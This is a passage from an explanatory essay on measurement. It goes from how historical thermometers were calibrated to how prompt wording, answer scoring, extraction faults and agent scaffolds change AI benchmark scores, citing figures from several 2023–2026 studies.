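Another approach is to use two instruments that respond to temperature, only one of which also responds to pressure. Camuffo found such a pair in Villa Vigoni, a house on Lake Como in Italy. The "barothermometer", probably from the 1930s, has an open U-shaped thermoscope and a sealed alcohol thermometer side by side on the same scale. The liquid rises in both tubes when the room warms, but only in the open one when the air pressure falls.

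The gap between the two levels therefore shows the pressure. An air thermoscope at room temperature moves by the equivalent of about 0.3 degrees for each hPa. Suppose the two tubes of an ideal pair agreed yesterday. If the sealed tube reads 18 °C today and the open tube 24 °C, the pressure has fallen by about 20 hPa. The maker of the Villa Vigoni instrument had not calibrated its thermoscope, so the owner could tell only whether the pressure was rising, a sign of fine weather, or falling, a sign of rain. A slide adjusted the open tube for the altitude of the house, from 0 to 700 m above sea level.

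The idea was old by then. In 1819 Alexander Adie had built the sympiesometer, a barometer for ships, by combining an ordinary mercury thermometer with a thermoscope filled with hydrogen and almond oil. Adie removed the effect of temperature to find the pressure, the reverse of what Amontons had done. Which quantity counts as the confound depends on what the observer wants to know.

Oceanographers turned the same arrangement into a precise method. They used reversing thermometers, in which the mercury column breaks off when the instrument turns upside down, so that it preserves the reading from that depth. According to LibreTexts' *Temperature and Salinity with Depth*, a ship usually lowered about 20 sampling bottles on one wire. Each carried a protected thermometer to measure temperature and an unprotected one to measure depth. Soule gives the formula

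D = (Tᵤ − T)/(Qρ),

where D is the depth in metres, Tᵤ is the unprotected reading, T is the protected reading and ρ is the average density of the water above, relative to fresh water. Q is the number of degrees by which a pressure of 0.1 kg per square centimetre, about that of one metre of water, raises the unprotected reading. With T = 4.00 °C, Tᵤ = 14.35 °C, Q = 0.01 and ρ = 1.035, the depth is 10.35/0.01035, or 1,000 m. Comparisons with the length of wire showed that the method was good to about 10 m.

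Observers had to correct both readings before using the difference between them to find depth. The mercury that had broken off kept expanding in the warm air on deck, so a small auxiliary thermometer recorded the temperature at which someone read the main one. Unevenness in each instrument's tube also caused errors, which a laboratory had to measure beforehand. Otherwise, observers would have attributed the part of the difference caused by these errors to depth.

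A pair like this works because the two instruments differ in their exposure to pressure, unlike Sagredo's three open thermoscopes.

### Why sealed thermometers still disagreed

Thermometers containing different liquids still gave different temperatures after the pressure was excluded and the fixed points were standardised. NYU's notes reproduce a table from Chang's book that compares three of them, in degrees Celsius.

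| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

They agree at 0 and 100 only because the maker set them that way. Between these points, a thermometer reads

100 × (V − V₀)/(V₁₀₀ − V₀),

where V is the volume of the liquid, and V₀ and V₁₀₀ are its volumes at the two fixed points. Two liquids agree throughout only if they expand in the same pattern. Water is an extreme case, because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands slowly at first. A water thermometer therefore lags far behind in the lower half of the scale.

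It seems natural to ask which liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, but answering that requires a thermometer that is already known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. NYU's notes set it out in four steps:

1. An observer wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. X can't be observed directly, so the observer infers it from something that can, such as the volume Y of a liquid.
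3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law, the observer would have to know the values of both X and Y, but the values of X are what the instrument was meant to supply.

The same difficulty affects AI benchmarks, since nobody has a separate record of a model's true ability to check its score against.

In 1772, De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by producing a temperature he could calculate. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing point and the boiling point should give a temperature halfway between them. His scale had 80 degrees, so a correct thermometer would read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

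De Luc's calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. Others disputed this. According to John Dalton's theory of heat, the mixture should be warmer than De Luc thought, and according to René-Just Haüy's, it should be cooler. To decide between them, an experimenter would have to measure how much heat water needs for each degree, which would require a thermometer that everyone trusted.

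### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that a thermometer gave the true temperature. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that he tested instead whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. In this easier test, the experimenter makes several thermometers of one type, varies their construction, and exposes them to the same temperature, which doesn't have to be known. If the thermometers disagree, the type fails.

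The reasoning depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can have only one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers read 354 and 360 degrees in the same place, at least one is wrong, and a type of thermometer that gives both readings can't serve as the standard. Chang regards the principle as an assumption that neither logic nor experience can prove.

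Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of four kinds of glass with an air thermometer. They had all agreed at 100 °C.

| Air | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

At 350 degrees on the air thermometer, readings from two of the mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Different kinds of glass expand by different amounts when heated, so the height of the mercury depends partly on the bulb. Air expands about 20 times as much as mercury, so the glass affects an air thermometer far less.

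Regnault compared air thermometers filled with air of different densities. At the freezing point, the pressure was 763 mm of mercury in one and 583 mm in the other. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340 °C. He concluded that air was the only substance he could use with confidence above 100 °C.

His apparatus still relied on mercury thermometers, which had failed the test. He used them to measure the temperature of some of the air, which sat in thin tubes outside the heated part. Chang defends this, arguing that any error in the result was small because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers differ very little at moderate temperatures.

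Failing the test is strong evidence against a type of thermometer, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor. If all air thermometers respond to temperature along the same curve, they will agree even if that curve is bent. Regnault's results therefore did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, a point made in NYU's notes on a later chapter. They also covered temperatures only up to about 340 °C. The test would also leave the experimenter without a standard if two types passed but disagreed with each other, or if every type failed.

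The result also depends on what counts as one type. Machin reports that hydrogen thermometers agreed with air thermometers, but Regnault found that a thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer near 320 °C. Air thermometers therefore pass as a type, but gas thermometers as a whole do not. Mercury thermometers might also have passed if Regnault had admitted only one kind of glass.

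More seriously, the test can miss an influence that all the specimens share. Sagredo's thermoscopes agreed closely for a year and would have agreed in any comparison within one room, but they would have disagreed if he had put one in melting snow in a valley and another in melting snow on a mountain. The experimenter has to think of the right thing to vary. Granados Mateo notes that one can always imagine something else, so Regnault had to judge when he had varied enough.

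Agreement between instruments is better evidence when they work in different ways, because they are less likely to share an error. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple (a device that turns a temperature difference into a voltage), and the results were all close to −40 °C.

In the 1850s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with James Joule on a theoretical definition of temperature that does not depend on any particular substance, which comparisons could not provide. Physicists could then estimate how far a real gas departs from an ideal one and correct for the difference. Modern gas thermometers use argon or helium instead of air because these gases behave more like an ideal gas.

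## How much do prompt wording, answer format and scoring rules change a score?

Regnault exposed several thermometers to the same temperature and checked whether their readings disagreed. Evaluators can run a similar test by giving one model the same questions in prompts that differ only in wording or layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the layout moved the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points on a single task.

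### Searching for the best and worst layout

The prompts in these tests consisted of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", each followed by text. Sclar and colleagues wrote rules for changing the parts that carry no meaning. A label can be in capitals, another mark can replace the colon, the fields can share a line or have a line each, and the options can be marked (A) and (B), [A] and [B], or with Roman numerals. These choices combine into a very large number of layouts for the same question.

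Testing every layout on every question would cost too much, so a program called FormatSpread searched for the extremes. For each of 53 tasks, it took ten layouts at random and repeated three steps:

1. Use the right and wrong answers so far to estimate a range of plausible accuracies for each layout.
2. Draw one accuracy at random from each range, and choose the layout with the highest draw.
3. Try that layout on a small batch of new questions and update its estimate.

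The program gave more questions to layouts that did well. A layout with few results still had a wide range of plausible scores, so it sometimes had the highest draw and was not ruled out too early. After using half its budget, the program picked the lowest draw instead, to find the worst layout.

The median gap between the best and worst prompt layouts was 7.5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Sclar and colleagues tested with 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Their program searched for extremes, so two layouts that evaluators happened to choose would usually differ by less.

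A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. Between LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B, whichever model led by at least two points in one layout trailed by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time. Giving every model on a leaderboard the same layout therefore does not guarantee that the layout shifts all their scores equally.

Many models now reason at length before they answer, and Epoch AI finds that the prompt typically has little effect on such models in simple benchmarks. Researchers have also re-examined how the older tests marked answers, and found that the marking caused some of the variation in scores.

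### Two ways to mark a multiple-choice answer

Sclar and colleagues took their main results from probabilities rather than written answers. The software shows the model the question, reads off the probability the model gives to each permitted answer, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

Evaluators can list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, or they can leave out the list and compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, which is called cloze scoring. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options are at a disadvantage, and some evaluators use a per-token average instead. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The short option scores higher by product, at 0.25 to 0.12,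 but the long option scores higher by per-token average, at 0.7 to 0.5.

The answer format and scoring rule can decide a result. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines small models compressed by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. It compared the same two versions of SmolLM2-1.7B on the same 2,000 questions each time. Compression appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points when answers were scored by the per-token average, and by an insignificant 0.8 points when they were scored by the product. With lettered options, compression appeared to lower accuracy by 13.6 points.

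*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) argues for marking by option probability because no program has to extract an answer from a text and the score is the same every time. It also argues that the method reduces the influence of the options' order and wording, but the evidence for lettered options suggests the opposite. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities are more sensitive to the prompt's format than written answers are, and more biased towards particular options. When Abbas and colleagues averaged their lettered results over two orders of the options, the apparent loss fell from 13.6 points to 7.3.

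The most probable letter may also differ from the answer the model would have written. A model trained for conversation might begin its reply with "The correct answer is (C)". Its first token is then "The", so the probabilities of the four letters in that position describe a reply it was unlikely to give. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from many school and university subjects. One version of Google's Gemma scored 30.2% by first token, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% by written answer. A Mistral model of the same size scored 53.2% and 53.6%, respectively.

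Letting the model write its answer is closer to how people use it, but then the extraction can fail. Abbas and colleagues found an example in safety testing. Their program counted a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if one of 30 phrases occurred in its first 200 characters. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that did not match the list, so the program missed them. It also missed refusals that came after a long preamble. On 90 replies that two people had labelled, the program found only a third of the refusals, while a corrected version found 80%. (The sample deliberately included some replies with these two faults, so a random sample would have made the first program look better.)

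### Does the fault lie with the models or with the marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the sensitivity to prompts comes from the marking. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the answers first with traditional methods, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities the model gave to each option, and then with a language model that judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

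On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when answers were scored by the probability the model gave each option. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when a model judged the answers. Changing the template doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so when accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing, the option probabilities must have stopped reflecting what the model knew.

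The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates rank the models identically and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models | Traditional marking | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

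The first three rows show a large improvement, but some of it may come from letting the models answer in their own way rather than from the change in marking. Under option probability the models wrote nothing, whereas the judge marked answers they had written freely. In MATH, both methods marked written answers, and the traditional one, a program that recognises equivalent expressions, was as steady as the judge. Evaluators therefore do not necessarily need a language model to mark answers well.

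The choice of judge model is another possible confound, because a different judge might give different marks. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with a judge from another company, the average scores of all seven models stayed within one point of the originals.

### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Better marking methods exist, but many benchmarks do not use them. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They ran each benchmark largely as released, then again after repairing the prompts, output limits and answer extraction, with a language model as judge. The table gives results for RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The last column averages the scores for its five parts.

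| Model | Option probability | Written answer | Written answer after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |

Gemma-4 loses 41 points if it has to write its answer, and Qwen3.6 gains 27. After the repairs, the two are practically equal. Neither method is therefore safe for every model, although for the eight models that Berriche and colleagues could mark both ways, the median gap was only 2.8 points. (They could not mark GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by option probability, because the companies' services do not provide the probabilities.)

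Both methods scored GPT-OSS at the level of guessing, which was far too low. Their agreement, like that of Sagredo's thermoscopes, did not mean the measurements were accurate.

Qwen3.6's 85.9% already includes one repair. The model originally scored 0% because the released code cut off every answer at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 reached while it was still reasoning. The CyberMetric benchmark's prompt told models to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of the 500 questions and scored 4.0%, which rose to 95.2% after the repairs.

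Such faults can affect even the strongest models' scores. The SecEval benchmark allowed only five tokens for an answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16 and returned an error message for every question. The scoring program searched these messages for the letters A to D, found some by accident, and scored GPT-5.4 at 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

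A fault can also inflate a score. On a task where models classified software weaknesses, the scorer left out every reply it could not parse. It could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, both correct, and reported an accuracy of 100%.

The choice of extraction rule hardly affects a model's score when the model answers in the expected format. Berriche and colleagues applied three rules to the same written answers from RedSage-Bench, and GPT-5.4 scored 90.7%, 90.7% and 90.2%. But Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3%, 80.0% and 79.0%. It usually gave the right letter and then kept writing, and the strictest rule rejected any answer with text after the letter.

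Berriche and colleagues also compared three prompts on a single task, in which the model reads a description of an attack and names the techniques the attackers used. One prompt contained only the question, one added four worked examples, and one included an instruction to reason step by step. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt had a median of 7 points and a maximum of 40. The scorer read only the last line of each reply, so a model got no credit for a correct technique that appeared only in its reasoning. Some of the 40-point gap may therefore come from where the model put its answer. The researchers did not measure how much of the gap was due to random variation.

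After all the repairs, every one of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The repaired scores may still be wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.0% to 71.8% on SecEval, and nobody knows which figure is closer to its real ability.

### Scoring rules that reward something else

All these rules try to count correct answers. A scoring rule can also reward a different ability. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares the usual count with six rules from school and university examinations, using 31 models. With negative marking on a question with n options, a wrong answer costs 1/(n − 1) of a point and leaving the question blank costs nothing. With four options, a blind guess is then worth

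1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

on average, so guessing brings no advantage. Another rule tells the model when it is wrong and lets it try again for less credit. A third has the model name the options that it considers wrong.

Negative marking had little effect on the models' ranking, but repeated attempts and elimination changed it more than rewording the prompt did. These changes are not errors, because the scoring rule changed what the test measures. A model that recovers well from a mistake may deserve a higher place on a test of that ability.

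### Steady averages and unsteady answers

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was only 52% for GPQA-Diamond, so for nearly half of those questions, whether the answer was right depended on the template. The averages moved little because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

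Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found the same pattern with 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When Ku shuffled the answer options, a small reasoning model missed 150 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 158 it had previously missed, so its score rose only from 56.7% to 57.5%. The shuffling was probably not the main cause of these changes, because even when the prompt stayed the same, the model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% of the questions.

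Such changes seem to matter much more when a problem counts as solved only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had one language model reword each problem about 20 times, used another to discard versions whose answer had changed, and tested eight open models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% in their original wording, but it answered every wording correctly for only 38.0% of the problems.

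This second figure is a worst case, in which small risks add up. If a model has a 4.5% chance of failing any one rewording of a problem it can solve, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%, and 38.0 is about 40% of 94.8. In practice, failures cluster on certain problems, so the average risk may be higher than 4.5%, but it is still far below the 57-point gap between the two scores.

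Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on the wording, since they lose more answers from rewording than they gain. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because a model that solves 95 of 100 problems can lose up to 95 answers but gain only five. Some of the losses may also come from bad rewordings. One rewording turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, such as how much thinner the third book is than the second. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, replied that it did not have enough information. The shortened version printed in the paper no longer gives any thickness, so Phi-4 may have been right. When other models did the rewording, checking and marking, the average share of problems lost fell from 46% to as little as 34%.

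### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Researchers also give language models opinion surveys to find out whether the models lean left or right, or which country's values they share. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three such surveys, using models from four families. It measured a model's consistency on each question as the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. A model that chooses "agree" in eight versions out of ten has a consistency of 0.8.

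The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The two were almost equal when words were replaced with synonyms (0.938 and 0.933), but differed more when the layout changed (0.873 for facts and 0.743 for opinions). Kamal and colleagues also report very low figures for shuffled options, 0.485 and 0.328. These are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps choosing the same option has to give a new letter when the option moves. In describing their method, they explain how they converted other labels back to the original letters, but they don't mention doing this for moved options.

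Even a modest inconsistency does more harm in a political survey than on a factual test, where errors from a bad prompt at least show up as wrong answers. A survey has no correct answers, so if a new layout moves a model from "agree" to "disagree", the evaluator records a different political view and can't tell which one is the model's own, or whether it has one. Forcing the model to pick an option can also affect the result, both in surveys and in multiple-choice safety tests.

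### What remains for leading models

Most of the large effects so far come from small or open models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also tested two leading commercial models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded the largest drop in score that each group of changes caused.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Paraphrases | Average of all four groups |
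|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

These drops, in percentage points, are upper estimates because Romanou and colleagues picked the worst change in each group and ran each test only once, so the figures include random variation. The largest drops in the first column come from misspelt, merged or missing words. Such errors matter to people who type carelessly, but they won't cause differences between two evaluators who both use the published questions. GPT-5's 5.7-point drop is harder to dismiss because it came from a paraphrase, which an evaluator might well write. GPT-5's setting allowed very little reasoning, which may partly explain the drop. But asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 points across three of the most harmful word-level changes.

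In Ku's tests of reasoning models, the choice of prompt had almost no effect. The three prompts were the plain question, an instruction to act as an expert and follow a set procedure, and a demand for a single letter. GPT-5, this time with its normal reasoning, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, Ku could rule out differences of more than two points. A worse prompt could have lowered these scores a great deal and did not, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better prompt to help.

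Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, which looks like a real effect. With only 198 questions, however, a score of about 77% has a standard error of

√(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030,

or 3.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or 4.2 points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 8.3 points, so 6 points are not enough. A benchmark would need about 380 questions to detect a difference of 6 points, and about 3,400 to detect one of 2.

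This calculation assumes that the two scores come from separate sets of questions. Using the same questions for both makes the comparison somewhat more precise, so the threshold of 8.3 points is too strict. But Epoch AI saw variation of about the same size when it changed nothing. Also, 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, and such extremes lie further apart than a typical pair.

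For a leading model that can reason before it answers, a difference of one or two points between sensible prompts on factual questions is mostly noise. Wording matters more for small models, for models with little room to reason, and for questions of opinion. Effects of 40 points or more come mainly from faults that keep a good answer from reaching the scorer, and these can affect any model. Some of these faults are easy to spot, such as the one behind Gemma-4's 4.0% on CyberMetric, which could not have come from ignorance alone because guessing among four options gets 25%. But its 45.7% on RedSage-Bench looks like the score of a mediocre model, and an evaluator would have to read the replies to discover that a fault had lowered it.

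## How much does the scaffold change a score?

An agent's scaffold gives the model new input after every step, so it can affect the result at many more points than the prompt in a multiple-choice test can. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and an agent solves one if its code changes pass the project's tests. Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Other comparisons have found differences ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points.

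### What differs between scaffolds

A scaffold builds the model's input and runs its tools. It also stores files and notes, checks results and selects what stays in the model's context (the text the model can process at one time), according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026). Two scaffolds can differ in how they do any of these jobs.

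A common simple scaffold is the act-and-observe loop, also known as ReAct, which UK AISI's hacking exercise uses. A more elaborate scaffold has the same model play several parts. A planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or explains what is wrong so that the planner can revise the list. Suppose a question asks for a distance in kilometres and the model finds it in miles. In the simple loop, the model might submit the figure in miles and fail, whereas a rater might notice the error first. But a bad plan could also mislead the actor, and every extra message takes time and uses up context.

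The choice of tools can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 261 runs of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, under a scaffold named Goose. The model tried 69 times to call a tool that did not exist, nearly always one for reading files. Goose has no file-reading tool, and other models read text files through its command line. Under OpenCode, a scaffold with a file-reading tool, Qwen never made this mistake.

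Long tasks outgrow the context, so the scaffold has to drop or shorten something. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave one model 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a context of only 20,480 tokens. One version of the scaffold supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, though the experiment can't show which of the two changes helped more. Shortening can also do harm. Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs of a DeepSeek model, the scaffold Nanobot had replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model saw it.

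Scaffolds also differ in how they plan, retry and stop. If a scaffold repeats a command after a brief network fault, the fault may never reach the model. Without retries, the model has to handle the fault itself and may wrongly treat a page as missing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, observed a case where a plan hurt Claude Opus 4.5's performance under Claude Code. The model wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 often ended its runs under Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, by offering further help, although no user was present.

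Even the way an agent submits its work can decide its score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, on software problems with the model GLM 5.1. In a bare set-up, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format in which one wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. It solved 19.3% of the problems. It solved 71.2% in the full set-up, where it edited the files and a program produced the patch. The full set-up included other improvements, but Zheng and colleagues name unusable patches as the main obstacle. As with multiple-choice answers that never reached the scorer, most of this 52-point gap does not reflect the model's ability at the task.

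### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the scaffold's effect under controlled conditions by running five models under three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The scaffolds were the act-and-observe loop, the scaffold with planner, actor and rater, and a plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each combination of model and scaffold got three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, and GAIA's own program marked the answers.

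These are the scores on the harder level, counting every attempt that broke off as wrong. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Act-and-observe loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
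| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

In the loop, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini by 7 points. If one lab had tested GPT-5.5 in the loop and another had tested Gemini with the plan-first scaffold, Gemini would have appeared 10 points better.

Starace's headline figure, a gap of 28 points for Opus, is larger than any in the table, but it depends on excluding faulty attempts. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended many attempts. The fault affected only the two scaffolds with planners, which used a different web tool from the loop. It spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the planner, actor and rater scaffold. Excluding them raises Opus's score under that scaffold from 70% to 84% and widens the gap from 14 points to 28.

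The real gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. Counting the faulty attempts as wrong treats a bug in someone else's software as a failure of the scaffold. Leaving them out assumes that they would have gone as well as the others, but they were probably long attempts at hard questions, because the fault tended to occur after the scaffold had removed old web results from a full context.

Even then, the gap does not isolate the effect of planning, because the loop also had different tools. Its agent had to operate a web browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Only the two planning scaffolds share the same tools, and Opus's scores under them differ by 4 points, or 1 point without the faulty attempts. The tools may therefore account for most of the 28 points.

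This also matters for Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, with faulty attempts excluded, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28 points, so Starace rejected the prediction. But if we compare only the two scaffolds with equal tools, the gap on the harder questions is 20 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini and between 2 and 4 for the other three models. On the easier questions it is 23 points for Haiku and less than 6 for every other model. Haiku, the weakest model, was the most sensitive to the scaffold on both levels, which fits the prediction better than Starace's rejection of it suggests.

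Starace had planned to let the models reason before they answered, but switched reasoning off to save money. Without it, a written plan may be a model's main opportunity to think ahead, so planning probably helped more than it would in normal use. The results were also incomplete for 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level, all with Anthropic's models. The Gemini and GPT-5.5 rows are complete, and with equal tools their gaps on the harder level are 11 and 4 points.

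### Coding agents and office work

Claw-SWE-Bench has 350 software problems in eight programming languages. In its first version, Zheng and colleagues ran nine models under the OpenClaw scaffold, and the best model beat the worst by 29.4 points. They also ran two of the models under five scaffolds. Scores differed across scaffolds by 27.4 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and by 12.5 for GLM 5.1.

The ranges of 29.4 points for models and 27.4 for scaffolds depend on which ones the researchers chose to include, so their similarity doesn't show that models and scaffolds are equally important. In BestHub's *How Harness Design Alters Coding Agent Scores*, model scores ranged from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini, a lightweight model, to 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 77.1%, so comparing only the top two models would have shown a difference of 0.9 points.

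Zheng and colleagues have since replaced these results with a larger experiment, which tests seven scaffolds with each of three models and runs each combination three times. The largest gap between scaffolds is now 24.3 points, again with Qwen, and the gap is 10.2 points with the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The best and worst models are 23.6 points apart when each model's scores are averaged over the seven scaffolds, and the best and worst scaffolds are 14.9 points apart when each scaffold's scores are averaged over the three models.

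Harness-Bench covers a wider range of work, such as cleaning sales records or collecting documents from applicants. Yao and colleagues ran seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 tasks and gave partial credit for each part the agent completed. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 under OpenCode to 25.9 under Goose, where the model kept requesting the missing tool. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, even without Qwen. Epoch AI also reports that the scaffold matters more for weaker models.

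Partial credit hides some of the variation between scaffolds. GLM-5.3's average scores span 8.5 points, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranges from 22.3% under Codex to 35.8% under OpenCode. The two measures can also rank scaffolds differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had its second-best average score under Claude Code but completed fewer tasks in full there than under any other scaffold. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so chance contributed to all these differences.

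The best scaffold can depend on the model and the benchmark. In Claw-SWE-Bench, a scaffold named Hermes Agent came first with all three models, but in Harness-Bench it came first with only one of ten. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scaffolds on six benchmarks and also found that their ranking changed with both. It recorded separately whether an agent solved the task and whether its run ended properly, because a run can end properly with the task unsolved, or earn credit and then crash. The scaffold that did best on one of these measures was not always the best on the other.

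Some gaps on public leaderboards are larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Yunbei Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes several from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on many benchmarks. On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% under SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software work, and 34% under a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. Each model solved 17 fewer problems, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the paper quotes 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. The paper notes that such figures come from different teams with different resources, and do not show which part of a scaffold made the difference.

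### Two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple grid games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and how to win by playing, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tests every model with the same deliberately minimal scaffold.

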